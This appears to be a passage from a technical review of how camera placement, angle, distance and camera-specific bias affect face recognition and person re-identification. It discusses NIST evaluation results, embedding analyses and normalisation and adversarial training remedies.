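Training on surveillance images removed 40% of the shortfall, so missing information explains at most 60% of it. As with re-ID, part of that improvement may come from new cues that work only on surveillance images.

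Large head turns are the exception, with almost no recovery. A lack of information in turned faces is unlikely to be the general explanation, because people score high on CFP and recent algorithms score high on police profiles. The web photographs may already have contained many turned heads, in which case more would add little. The new training images may also have been too few to teach the network much about pose.

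### Distance and low resolution

Very small face images can cause false matches as well as misses. For example, Grother says that comparing a face image of 32 by 24 pixels with one of 142 by 142 pixels can produce a high similarity score for two different people. He advises keeping such unusual inputs out of the network.

By the same likelihood-ratio argument, a tiny picture contains little evidence about who is in it, so a well-calibrated system would give it a score too low to pass a strict threshold. The high score means that the network has placed the picture in a part of the embedding space where distances are unreliable. This resembles the grouping of blurred images that Pathak and Rawat describe in re-ID. It can happen even if blur was not a clue to identity in training, because a network may produce similar embeddings for all pictures that lack the details it learned to detect.

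Moderately small faces are much less of a problem. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) reports that NIST's first Face in Video Evaluation obtained its best accuracy on clips from a turnstile. The distance between the eyes in those clips grew from about 20 to about 55 pixels as people approached, whereas the passport standard calls for 120.

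At long range, differences in air temperature cause turbulence, which bends light and distorts the image of the face. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) reports tests with long lenses and people who cooperated, using a gallery of 48,000 and a threshold that produced false alarms in 1% of searches. Recognition was possible at 300 metres even in strong turbulence, but accuracy decreased significantly at 650 metres and beyond.

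The more obvious causes of that decrease are lost detail and training, since few networks are likely to have seen images distorted by turbulence. A shortcut is a poor explanation because turbulence makes the query less similar to everyone in a gallery of ordinary photographs, without favouring any particular wrong match. Hom and colleagues stress that results differ widely between algorithms, so the image can't account for all of the loss.

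### People who don't look at the camera

The 2017 evaluation tested 36 algorithms from 16 developers on videos of people who mostly paid no attention to the cameras. The algorithms date from December 2015, so their error rates are outdated, but the experiments still give the clearest measurements of how camera placement affects face recognition.

In one test, three cameras filmed the same people at the same moment as they walked along a mock-up of an aircraft boarding bridge, so clothes, hairstyles and expressions were identical and only the camera's position differed. In another, cameras filmed people queuing for food in a sports arena from heights of 1.83 and 2.44 metres. The table gives miss rates, the percentage of searches that failed to find a person who was in a gallery of 480.

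| Place | Camera | NEC | Eyedea | 3M Cogent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 1.83 metres | 13 | 32 | 43 |
| Arena | 2.44 metres | 15 | 39 | 63 |
| Boarding bridge | left | 26 | 50 | 53 |
| Boarding bridge | ceiling | 26 | 46 | 53 |
| Boarding bridge | right | 35 | 64 | 62 |
| Boarding bridge | all three combined | 16 | 38 | 41 |

Raising the arena camera by 61 centimetres lowered the share of people found by 2 percentage points for NEC's algorithm and 20 for 3M Cogent's. NEC's algorithm found 85% of the people from the higher camera, so at most 15% can have been unrecognisable in that footage. 3M Cogent's missed 63%, so missing information can't explain at least 48 points of its misses. The most likely cause is that the algorithm handled faces seen from above badly. A shortcut is unlikely to explain these misses. The gallery contained only frontal photographs, so no stranger in it shared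 the high camera's angle.

On the boarding bridge, switching from the ceiling camera to the right-hand one raised miss rates by 9 to 18 points. Combining the three cameras worked better than using any one of them, so each must have caught some people the others missed.

Grother and colleagues also tried changing people's behaviour instead of the cameras. A device that attracted attention with sound and video lowered NEC's miss rate from 26% to 10% and 3M Cogent's from 53% to 20%. A screen showing people a live picture of themselves helped less, because they waved and pulled faces at it. Making people wait in a queue instead of letting them walk freely lowered 3M Cogent's miss rate from 53% to 23%.

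Operators can also adapt the gallery to the camera angle. Adding two photographs of each person, one with the head turned 22° to each side, roughly halved the share of people missing from the first ten results for Morpho (from 19% to 10%) and 3M Cogent (from 18% to 9%). It made little difference for NEC, which already missed only 4%. The search videos stayed the same, so they must have contained enough information to find the additional people, and the difficulty lay in comparing faces across angles.

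The largest effect of this kind appeared in television and press footage, where people often turn their heads. When the footage was compared with still photographs, NEC's algorithm missed 42% of the people and 3M Cogent's missed 60%. When it was compared with other videos, the miss rates fell to 6% and 27%. The two tests used different galleries, but Grother and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater chance that two videos show a person in the same pose. An algorithm that depends so strongly on a shared pose may also rate strangers in that pose as too similar, so it needs testing on different people filmed at the same angle.

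Some failures occur regardless of the algorithm. For example, the camera captures no usable face when someone walks past looking at a phone under a peaked cap. Among the causes of error that an operator can influence, Grother and colleagues rank the choice of algorithm first, camera placement second, and the type and number of cameras last.

#### The same videos nine years later

NIST ran newer algorithms on the 2015 videos as part of its 2024 evaluation, and Hom and colleagues give the best results from each year. Each test allows the same number of false positives in both years.

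| Videos | People in the gallery | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Television and press footage | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The videos didn't change, so the improvement shows that little of the original error rate was due to missing information. In the concourse, at most 5% of the people were unrecognisable, so the algorithms caused at least 30 percentage points of the 35% miss rate in 2015. In the luggage area, they caused almost all of the 45% miss rate, even though low resolution and steep angles had made the footage look unsuitable for face recognition.

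NIST tests the algorithms as sealed software, without access to their training data or embeddings, so it can't tell whether developers reduced the networks' reliance on a misleading cue or improved how they handle steep angles. Most of the gallery photographs were frontal, so a stranger's photograph had little chance of scoring higher because it shared the query's angle. Better handling of difficult views is therefore the more plausible explanation. The television and press footage still has a miss rate of 20%, but its reference photographs are uncontrolled too.

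The 2024 evaluation added cameras on poles and drones, at distances from close range to more than a kilometre. The galleries contain about 559 people on average, with photographs from several horizontal and vertical angles and videos of people walking. An algorithm can therefore compare a drone image with a reference picture taken from a similar angle, which is easier than matching it to a passport photograph. Strangers in the gallery can also share the query's angle, so the test is better suited than the frontal galleries of 2015 to showing whether an algorithm relies on camera angle.

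#### False alarms in use

Most people who pass a surveillance camera aren't on a watchlist, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people pass in a day, 10 of them are on the list, and the system misses 5% of those 10 and raises a false alarm for 1% of everyone else. It produces about 100 false alarms and 9 or 10 correct ones. If a change of light or angle doubles the false alarm rate, the system produces about 200 false alarms a day, while the number of correct alarms stays about the same.

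Hom and colleagues cite the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid as a real-world case. The US Federal Trade Commission said the chain's system "generated thousands of false-positive matches", and in 2023 it banned Rite Aid from using facial surveillance for five years. The number of false matches alone isn't enough to determine whether poor images, the threshold or the algorithm caused them.

### Error rates by type of photograph

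Face recognition algorithms make few errors on still photographs when pose and light are controlled. In April 2025, Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reported a best error rate of 0.07% for searches of mugshots in a gallery of 12 million people. In an earlier NIST test that simulated aircraft boarding, the top seven algorithms identified at least 99.5% of passengers at the first attempt, using a single stored photograph of each.

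Border photographs are harder to match. The company mentioned earlier, which had a false non-match rate of about 1% on them, ranked near the middle of the field in March 2026. Rankings also change with the type of image. In the same update, ROC's new algorithm came fourth on police portraits and fifth on pairs of border photographs, but fourteenth when one of the faces was turned by at least 45°, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Even among the best systems, accuracy on frontal faces is an imperfect guide to accuracy on turned ones.

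Improvement also varies between tests. According to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025), one vendor's new version made 66.6% fewer errors than its predecessor when searching with 90° profiles, but only 6.9% fewer when comparing border photographs with kiosk pictures. The remaining kiosk errors may come mainly from pictures that lost detail to poor light, focus or framing, since errors caused by pose would probably have fallen along with the profile errors. However, one vendor's results are weak evidence for this.

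Older systems did far worse on ordinary photographs. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2024) shows that one developer's false non-match rate, at a false match rate of one in a million, fell from 28% in 2017 to less than 0.2% in 2024. In his 2026 talk, Grother lists very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injuries as the main sources of the remaining errors. Of these, only image quality depends on the recording conditions, and poor quality can destroy information as well as mislead a network.

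Grother also separates faults caused by the person, such as closed eyes or a turned head, from faults in the installation, such as a camera mounted too high, bad light or a lens out of focus. Retaking the picture can often correct a fault caused by the person. An installation fault affects every picture from that camera until someone fixes it, so the camera becomes its own domain.

How much harm this does depends on the source of the reference pictures. If a badly lit gate compares travellers with their passport photographs, the poor light affects only one picture in each pair, and the gate will probably reject more travellers. If an employer both enrols and checks its staff at that gate, both pictures in each pair are badly lit. The network may then score two employees as more alike than it would in good light, and the false match rate may rise. An operator can check for this, without knowing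 how the network works, by measuring how often pictures of different people from the same camera match at the threshold in use.

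## Measurements of camera and angle information inside trained models

Error counts can show that a camera causes errors but not what happens inside the model. Researchers with access to the embeddings can check whether images group by camera, which direction an embedding moves when the camera changes, and whether removing that movement improves matching. In *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-Identification*, Song, Park and Lee (2025) tested twelve re-ID models for grouping by camera and measured how much a correction improved matching. They studied the movement in three of those models.

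### Clusters compared with camera labels

Song and colleagues first compute embeddings for all the images in a dataset. A clustering algorithm then sorts the embeddings into groups by similarity, without using any labels. If the embeddings depended only on identity, each cluster would contain the images of one person. To find out how much the clusters reveal about the camera, the study uses normalised mutual information (NMI). A common version divides the mutual information between cluster $u$ and camera $c$ by the average of their entropies:

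$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(u;c)}{H(u) + H(c)}$$

Suppose four people each appear equally often on two cameras. If the model groups the images perfectly, with one cluster per person, knowing an image's cluster doesn't help predict its camera, so the NMI between cluster and camera is 0. If the model instead puts each person's images from the two cameras into separate clusters, there are eight clusters, each with images from only one camera. The NMI is then 2 ln 2 / (ln 8 + ln 2) = 0.5, or 50 on the study's scale of 0 to 100.

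Even a perfect model can score above 0. If two of the four people pass only camera 1 and the other two pass only camera 2, knowing the person reveals the camera, and perfect clusters score 67. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate the NMI between the true identity labels and the cameras. Only a score above this baseline suggests camera bias. The table gives the baseline and the scores of four models.

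| Clusters based on | MSMT17 | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | PersonX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True identities (baseline) | 19.2 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SOLIDER | 21.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| TransReID | 23.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| ISR | 30.3 | 9.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| CC | 32.5 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

SOLIDER and TransReID were trained on MSMT17 with identity labels. CC, a ResNet-50, was trained on the same images without identity labels, and ISR was trained on unlabelled videos from outside all four datasets. TransReID also receives the camera's number during training, which is meant to help it compensate for camera differences. SOLIDER doesn't receive this number, yet TransReID scores higher than SOLIDER on every dataset.

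The paper concludes that camera bias grows when a model moves to an unfamiliar domain. The NMI scores only partly support this. TransReID's excess over the baseline rises from 4.4 points on MSMT17 to 7.2 on Market-1501, but SOLIDER's falls from 2.1 to 0.9 and CC's from 13.3 to 10.7. The distances between embeddings are better evidence. For a model trained on Market-1501, same-camera and different-camera distances overlap less on MSMT17 than on Market-1501.

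NMI also rises when a model splits each person's images into many small clusters, even if the split has nothing to do with the camera. If every image were its own cluster, each cluster would contain images from only one camera, and 20,000 images spread evenly over six cameras would give an NMI of about 31. CC's clusters match the true identities less well than SOLIDER's, so some of CC's high NMI may come from this splitting. Shuffling images among clusters of the same sizes and recomputing NMI would show how much.

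### How an embedding moves when the camera changes

Camera information would be hard to remove if changing cameras shifted different people's embeddings in different directions, because no single correction would suit everyone. Song and colleagues tested for this in a model trained on MSMT17 without identity labels, which produces 384-dimensional embeddings. For each person in CUHK03, they averaged the embeddings from each camera and subtracted one average from the other to get that person's displacement between the cameras. They then compared the displacements of different people.

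In some dimensions, a change of camera shifted different people's embeddings in similar directions. These were the dimensions in which the cameras' average embeddings differed most. Changing the camera therefore acts partly like adding the same numbers to everyone's embedding.

To measure the harm, the researchers subtracted each camera's average embedding from the embeddings of its images in selected dimensions. Subtracting it in all 384 dimensions improved mAP, and subtracting it in only the 50 most camera-sensitive dimensions (13%) gave about half of that improvement. The 50 least sensitive dimensions gave almost none, and it took the 350 least sensitive to reach half. Two other models, with 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, showed the same tendencies.

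### Correcting the embeddings camera by camera

The full correction, called camera-specific feature normalisation, also adjusts for spread. For an embedding $f$ from camera $c$, it is

$$\hat f = \frac{f - m_c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $m_c$ is the mean and $\sigma_c$ the standard deviation of all embeddings from that camera, calculated separately for each dimension. It needs camera labels but no identity labels, and the model itself stays the same.

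Take a single dimension and two people seen by two cameras:

| Image | Value | Camera mean | Standard deviation | Mean subtracted | Fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, camera 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ben, camera 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Anna, camera 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Ben, camera 2 | 11 | 9 | 2 | +2 | +1 |

If the query is an image of Anna from camera 1, an image of Ben from the same camera is at a distance of 2 and an image of Anna from camera 2 is at a distance of 5, so Ben ranks first. Subtracting the means reduces Anna's distance to 1 and leaves Ben's at 2, which already corrects the ranking. Dividing by the standard deviations then brings the two images of Anna together.

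Bhattacharya and colleagues show when this works. They assume that the camera turns an unbiased embedding $z^*$ into $z = \alpha_c z^* + \beta_c$, with a scale $\alpha_c$ and a shift $\beta_c$ that are fixed for each camera. The camera's mean is then $\alpha_c \mu^*_c + \beta_c$ and its standard deviation $\alpha_c \sigma^*_c$, where $\mu^*_c$ and $\sigma^*_c$ describe the unbiased embeddings of the people it filmed. Substituting these gives

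$$\frac{z - m_c}{\sigma_c} = \frac{\alpha_c z^* + \beta_c - \alpha_c \mu^*_c - \beta_c}{\alpha_c \sigma^*_c} = \frac{z^* - \mu^*_c}{\sigma^*_c}.$$

The camera's scale and shift cancel, but $\mu^*_c$ and $\sigma^*_c$ remain, and they depend on who walked past. Suppose camera 2 had recorded values of 11 for Ben and 15 for Carla, and had never filmed Anna. Its mean would be 13 and its standard deviation 2, so Ben's corrected value would be −1, the same as Anna's on camera 1, and the correction would create a false match. The correction is safest when all the cameras see a similar mix of people.

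#### Gains on unseen and familiar domains

The table gives mAP, in percent, before and after the correction. MSMT17 is familiar to every model in it except ISR.

| Model | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | MSMT17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 22.5 → 30.0 | 8.4 → 13.5 | 29.8 → 32.2 |
| TransReID | 43.1 → 52.5 | 29.9 → 34.5 | 67.8 → 66.7 |
| ISR | 70.2 → 71.9 | 38.6 → 42.3 | 32.5 → 34.2 |
| SOLIDER | 72.4 → 79.2 | 53.9 → 58.7 | 77.1 → 77.0 |

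All twelve models that Song and colleagues tested improved on every dataset they hadn't been trained on. The models trained on MSMT17 with identity labels gained nothing or got slightly worse on that dataset. They have less camera bias to remove. The high baseline of 19.2 also means that MSMT17's cameras recorded rather different people, so subtracting a camera's average probably removes some identity information too.

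The gain comes from treating each camera separately. On CUHK03, the camera-specific correction raised the 384-dimensional model from 27.2% to 35.7% mAP, while using one mean and standard deviation for all images raised it only to 28.8%. Subtracting the camera means alone gave 34.7%, so most of the harm comes from the shift in means between cameras. Re-ranking doesn't remove the problem, since adding the correction to it raised the same model from 67.7% to 76.3% on Market-1501. The correction lowered accuracy with only five images per camera, began to help at about 25, and levelled off above 100.

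NMI is a poor predictor of how much a model gains from the correction. On Market-1501, SOLIDER's NMI is only 0.9 above the baseline and the correction lowers it by 0.4, yet mAP rises by 6.8 points. ISR's NMI starts further above the baseline, but its mAP rises by only 1.7 points. NMI depends only on which images are grouped together, while mAP also depends on their order, so a shift too small to split a cluster can still push correct images down the ranking.

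TransReID's gain of 9.4 points on Market-1501 closes about a fifth of the gap to a version trained on that dataset, which reaches 87.0% according to Bhattacharya and colleagues. SOLIDER's gain closes about a third of its 21-point gap. These shares are rough because the figures come from different papers. The correction can miss part of the bias, since it removes only what all images from a camera have in common.

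Bhattacharya and colleagues found much smaller gains when they tried to repeat the result. They applied the same correction to TransReID for the same transfer from MSMT17 to Market-1501, and mAP rose only from 42.9% to 44.8%. With CLIP-ReID, the correction changed mAP by between −0.1 and +1.6 points across six pairs of datasets. They don't explain the difference from the original study, but it may come from how they calculate the averages. Their text describes separate averages for query and gallery images, while their pseudocode pools the two. Their own method starts from these averages and then adjusts the correction for the queries, drawing each query towards its nearest gallery images. A version that leaves the network unchanged reached 51.6%, close to the original study's result, so TransReID's embeddings do seem to contain a removable camera shift of about that size.

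### Angle, brightness and background

A camera label reflects many things, including the background, the light and the direction from which people are usually seen. Song and colleagues separated some of these by correcting for groups other than cameras. For body angle, they sorted 4,387 Market-1501 images into front, back and side views, using software that locates body joints. They normalised the 384-dimension model's embeddings by angle, by camera, or by each combination of the two.

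| Correction | mAP | Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 76.0 |
| By angle | 75.0 | 81.1 |
| By camera | 76.2 | 84.1 |
| By angle and camera | 80.5 | 87.2 |

Correcting by angle added 6.7 points of mAP, and correcting by camera added 7.9. If the two corrections removed entirely separate shifts, together they might add about 14.6 points. They added 12.2, so the shifts overlap, but not by much. A test with only front views supports this, since correcting by camera still raised mAP from 84.1% to 91.1%. The angle gain is larger than the effects of about 1 to 3 points that Sun and Zheng found, perhaps because their models had trained on images from the same cameras they were tested on.

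The researchers also applied eight simple edits to the images, such as blurring and darkening. Some edits, including darkening, moved the embeddings of different images in similar directions, much as a change of camera does. Grouping images by brightness, sharpness or size and normalising within each group also raised accuracy. Grouping by both size and camera gave about 1.5 points more mAP than grouping by camera alone.

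These results count against Bhattacharya and colleagues' claim that camera bias comes essentially from the background. They argue that a re-ID model can identify the camera only from the background, and that the training loss rewards any cue that helps with classification. The second point agrees with the theory described earlier. But colour, sharpness and angle can also identify a camera, and the paper doesn't test the claim by removing backgrounds. Tian and colleagues replaced backgrounds and showed that they can matter a great deal, at least in an older network. To measure how much of camera bias comes from the background, researchers could give all images the same background and see how much of the gain from the camera correction disappears.

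#### Bias without a link between camera and identity

Song and colleagues also trained a model on PersonX, where every person appears equally often on every camera, so the training loss does not directly reward using the camera as a clue. The correction still raised mAP from 12.7% to 18.8% on Market-1501 and from 4.5% to 7.0% on CUHK03.

Camera bias on new data can therefore arise without a domain shortcut in the strict sense, because a model may never have learned to cancel out the effects of colour and angle from cameras it hasn't seen. The model in this experiment was weak on real photographs, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias in ordinary models comes from shortcuts and how much from this failure to learn. Even so, the result means that the gain from the correction measures the harm done by camera information, whether or not training rewarded the model for using it.

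### When clusters become training labels

Camera bias can reinforce itself in models trained without identity labels. Methods such as CC compute embeddings, cluster them, treat each cluster as a person, train on these pseudo-labels and repeat. If the embeddings group by camera, Anna's images from cameras 1 and 2 may end up in different clusters. The next round of training then rewards the network for telling those images apart, and the easiest way is to encode the camera more strongly.

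Song and colleagues tested this with 500 people from Market-1501, using five images of each person from each of three cameras. They split some people into three false identities, either by camera or at random. With correct labels, the camera carries no information about identity. When every person is split by camera, each label corresponds to one camera, and knowing the camera lowers the best possible loss by ln 3, or 1.10 nats. A random split also adds label errors but gives the model almost no reason to encode the camera.

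At equal label accuracy, models trained on camera-split labels always did worse than models trained on randomly split labels. Randomly split labels with an accuracy of 91.9% gave a better model than camera-split labels with 93.8%. In a second test, with true labels and a fixed number of images from MSMT17, accuracy fell as the number of cameras per person decreased, and it dropped sharply when each person appeared on only one camera.

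Single-camera clusters are common in real unsupervised training. When CC trained on MSMT17, about 80% of its clusters contained images from only one camera at the start, and about 35% still did at the end. Correcting the embeddings by camera before clustering raised mAP on MSMT17 from 29.8% to about 45%, as did leaving single-camera clusters out of training. Both changes together raised it to 49.1%. The NMI with the camera labels fell from 32.5 to 23.8, compared with the baseline of 19.2.

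Applying the correction to the finished CC model raised mAP by only 2.4 points on the same dataset, while the changes during training raised it by 19.3. Subtracting a shift from the finished model therefore could not undo most of the damage, because the biased labels had kept the network from learning what the same person looks like on different cameras.

### Reading a cue from an embedding

Researchers can also look for nuisance information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the nuisance factor from the embedding alone. In *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025) trained four body recognition networks on 1.9 million images from nine datasets, several of them with clothing changes. A linear probe could predict from the embeddings whether a person was walking towards the camera or across its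 view. Another could identify which of three datasets an image came from, even for people whose images weren't used to train the probe.

The more accurate networks contained more information about the viewing angle, which suggests that angle information doesn't always do harm. A probe can use even a small difference, whereas a search ranks images by distance. In the earlier example with Anna and the stranger, the ranking flipped only when the camera's weight passed 0.57, but a probe could have identified the camera at a much lower weight.

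*AttriBE* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured angle information differently, using a neural network to estimate the mutual information between embeddings and several attributes. It tested three re-ID models on BRIAR, a dataset with images taken from up to a kilometre away and from drones. Information about yaw, the direction a person faces, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the final embedding. In the model PFD, it dropped from about 0.75 to 0.4. SemReID, which had the highest rank-1 accuracy at 34.8%, retained the least yaw information. But PFD was more accurate than the third model, DC-Former, and retained more attribute information, so the three models don't show a consistent relationship between accuracy and retained attribute information.

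The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a probe can succeed on an embedding that has lost much of its angle information. If the estimate of 0.4 is in nats, that much information is enough in principle to tell front views from side views about 91% of the time. Information about pitch, the vertical angle, declined less than information about yaw in the later layers. This is relevant to camera height because a higher camera sees people at a different pitch.

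Removing information from embeddings is a more direct test of whether it harms recognition than reading it out. Metz and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which a set of embeddings varies most, then deleted the leading ones. This raised rank-1 accuracy for nearly every combination of network and dataset. The relative gain reached almost 90% on DeepChange but at most 10% on HumanID, a set of videos of people walking. The less accurate networks generally gained more, even though the angle was harder to predict from their embeddings. The study doesn't establish what the deleted directions encoded, so its gains, unlike those from Song and colleagues' corrections, can't be attributed to camera or angle in particular.

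#### Face embeddings

Metz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which simple linear classifiers recovered viewpoint and lighting from face embeddings. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, looked at how such factors move the embedding. They generated artificial faces, changed one attribute at a time and recorded the direction of movement as a vector $v$ of length 1. For pairs of nearby embeddings of the same person, they averaged

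$$1 - v \cdot v'.$$

The result is 0 if both embeddings move in the same direction and about 1 if the directions are unrelated. A low value means that changing the attribute moves embeddings in a consistent direction, as changing the camera does in re-ID. For FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace, the values were lowest for head angle and age and highest for contrast and illumination, so pose affects the direction more consistently than light does. Because every vector has length 1, the measure ignores how far the embedding moves, so it doesn't show whether turning the head changes a match.

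Leroy and colleagues also tested 40 labelled attributes on photographs of 1,965 celebrities. In all five networks they examined, attributes that varied less between photographs of the same person tended to have more influence on distances between people (correlations of −0.57 to −0.66). The theory predicts this, since a cue reduces the training loss more when it stays constant for each person. By the same logic, eyeglasses should influence a network more if the people in its training data rarely take them off.

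Eyeglasses are easy to detect from a face embedding. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) fitted a linear map from face embeddings to those of general image-and-text models, using only pairs of embeddings of the same pictures. Text queries such as "a person wearing eyeglasses" then found matching faces from the mapped embeddings about as well as from the general models' own embeddings, although the face networks had been trained only on identity labels. The study didn't test pose, light or camera, and work that tries to recover the individual camera from a face embedding is hard to find.

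*SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) changed such attributes inside face embeddings. It broke the embeddings down into many separate features, identified those linked to descriptions such as "wearing a baseball hat", and strengthened one feature at a time. The paper reports that these edits had "negligible impact on identity matching". An attribute can therefore be easy to read and alter in an embedding but have little effect on which faces match, at least for edits of this strength.

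Pose might behave differently because it has a consistent direction in the embedding. *Pose-invariant face recognition via feature-space pose frontalization* (2025) uses a similar regularity by adding a learned correction, controlled by the estimated head pose, to the embedding of a profile image. A test closer to the one for re-ID would subtract the average embedding at each head angle and count false matches between profile images of different people before and after. If false matches became rarer at the same false non-match rate, the angle information had been causing some of them.

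## Intervention studies: what removing domain cues gains and costs

Subtracting a camera's average from a finished embedding, as Song and colleagues did, only partly corrects the harm, so most remedies change how the network trains. Each remedy also serves as an experiment. If it suppresses a cue, leaves the data and the rest of the network unchanged, and raises accuracy in places absent from the training data, the cue was probably hurting accuracy there. But the remedy may have improved training for reasons unrelated to the cue, or it may help with unfamiliar values of a nuisance factor that never predicted identity.

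### Instance normalisation

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, called channels, each of which records how strongly one pattern occurs at each position. Instance normalisation (IN) rescales each channel of each image separately. For the value $x_p$ at position $p$, it computes

$$\mathrm{IN}(x_p) = \gamma\,\frac{x_p - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta,$$

where $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel within that one image. The learned numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the same for all images. Batch normalisation (BN), the more common layer, uses the same formula but takes the mean and standard deviation from a whole batch, so differences between images survive.

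If a channel has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 at four positions, a second camera that doubles the contrast and adds 3 gives 7, 11, 15 and 19. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, instance normalization (IN) maps both sets to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. In general, $\mathrm{IN}(ax+b) = \mathrm{IN}(x)$ for any positive $a$. A change in overall contrast, or a colour cast that adds the same amount everywhere, scales and shifts the first feature maps in this way, so IN cancels it there except near the image border. IN only approximately cancels a cast that strengthens red more than blue, because each channel mixes the colours.

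IN also loses identity information. The values 7, 11, 15 and 19 could equally come from a different person in lighter clothes with a bolder pattern, and the formula would remove that difference too. But IN leaves most of the background in place, because it removes only the average and the contrast, and shapes such as the outline of a doorway remain.

Jia, Ruan and Hospedales (2019), in *Frustratingly Easy Person Re-Identification*, tested DualNorm, which puts IN in the early layers of MobileNetV2, a small image network, and BN on the embedding. They trained on the same five datasets as Yang and Tian and tested on four small ones, where each query has one correct match. The table gives rank-1 accuracy in percent.

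| Network | VIPeR | PRID | GRID | i-LIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 42.1 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 66.3 |
| BN on the embedding | 48.1 | 47.2 | 31.3 | 71.2 |
| IN in the first six of eight blocks | 52.7 | 54.1 | 39.7 | 70.5 |
| Both (DualNorm) | 53.9 | 60.4 | 41.4 | 74.8 |
| IN in all eight blocks, no BN on the embedding | 42.3 | 37.3 | 29.2 | 65.1 |

DualNorm raised rank-1 accuracy by 33.2 points on PRID, 8.5 on i-LIDS, and 11.8 and 12.8 on two other datasets. The PRID gain is so large partly because the baseline was weak. Another team's version of the unchanged network scored 38.9% on PRID, which would reduce the gain to 21.5 points. i-LIDS has only 60 queries, so a gain of 8.5 points is about five more people correctly matched.

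Putting instance normalization (IN) in all eight blocks removes most of its benefit. In ResNet-50, extending IN to the last block lowered rank-1 accuracy from 48.5% to 24.6% on VIPeR and from 71.3% to 32.8% on i-LIDS. IN removes each channel's average and contrast, which in early channels depend heavily on the camera and the light because those channels mostly respond to colours and edges. Later channels probably respond to larger features such as a bag or a hairstyle, and the overall strength of that response, which IN also removes, helps identify the person.

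BN on the embedding is harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues say it evens out differences in viewpoint, body size and pose between datasets. But in ordinary use, BN applies averages stored during training to new images, so it can't centre the embeddings of a new camera. They also say BN steadies training, which may explain much of its 20-point gain on PRID. If so, the gain is only weak evidence of a harmful cue.

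When Yang and Tian added DualNorm to their own ResNet-50 method, rank-1 accuracy rose from 67.8% to 74.0% on PRID and by 1 to 2 points on VIPeR and i-LIDS, but fell from 60.3% to 54.2% on GRID. They suspect that instance normalization removes information about the person along with information about the dataset.

Style Normalization and Restitution (SNR), one of two later methods that try to keep the identity information, applies instance normalization and then restores the part of the removed information that helps to identify people. In scores collected by Zhang and colleagues, SNR beats DualNorm on i-LIDS (84.1% against 74.8%) but trails it on PRID (52.1% against 60.4%) and, by about 1 point, on VIPeR and GRID. These scores come from separate papers, so they don't isolate the effect of the restored information.

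MetaBIN mixes the two kinds of normalisation. As Lee and colleagues describe it, each channel has its own learned weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$y = \alpha\,\mathrm{BN}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{IN}(x).$$

Domain cues lower the ordinary training loss, so that loss would be a poor guide for setting $\alpha$. MetaBIN therefore uses meta-learning, as Guo and colleagues did for faces, and adjusts $\alpha$ on training datasets held back in each round. If a channel's average brightness helps on the other datasets but misleads on those held back, its $\alpha$ should move towards IN. The method can only detect cues that vary between the training datasets, and neither half of the formula removes the shapes in a background. This is consistent with the maps described earlier, in which MetaBIN often gave weight to the background.

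### Adversarial and causal training

Instance normalization (IN) removes the same statistics from every image, whatever they represent. Adversarial training targets any information that reveals the dataset. Yang and Tian found that plain adversarial training didn't help, and they use a theorem to trace this to the link between dataset and person. Their method breaks that link by giving an image's features the style of another dataset.

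Take an image of Anna from Market-1501, with feature map $f$. The method removes the map's own mean and covariance, then gives it the average mean and covariance of a different training dataset, such as CUHK03. In matrix form this is

$$f^* = L_j L_i^{-1}(f - \mu_i) + \mu_j,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean of the image's own feature map, $\mu_j$ is that of the new dataset, and each $L$ is a matrix for which $LL^T$ equals the corresponding covariance. With a single channel, this amounts to IN followed by the brightness and contrast of CUHK03. The restyled map keeps Anna's identity label but gets the dataset label CUHK03. If the new dataset is chosen at random, its label says nothing about the person, and the theorem's lower bound falls to zero.

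The training objective is

$$L_{CE} + \gamma\,(L^*_{CE} - L^*_{ADV}),$$

with $\gamma = 0.25$. $L_{CE}$ is the identity loss on the original features and $L^*_{CE}$ the identity loss on the restyled ones. $L^*_{ADV}$ is the loss of a second network that guesses the dataset label of the restyled features, and the minus sign rewards embeddings that make it fail. At test time, the method can also restyle each new image once for every training dataset and average the resulting embeddings. The table gives averages over the same four small test sets, with ResNet-50.

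| Training and testing | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Identity loss only | 59.4 | 63.8 |
| With restyled features | 61.1 | 65.3 |
| With restyled features and the adversary | 62.7 | 66.8 |
| With restyled features, also restyled at test time | 65.1 | 68.8 |
| All of these | 67.8 | 70.9 |

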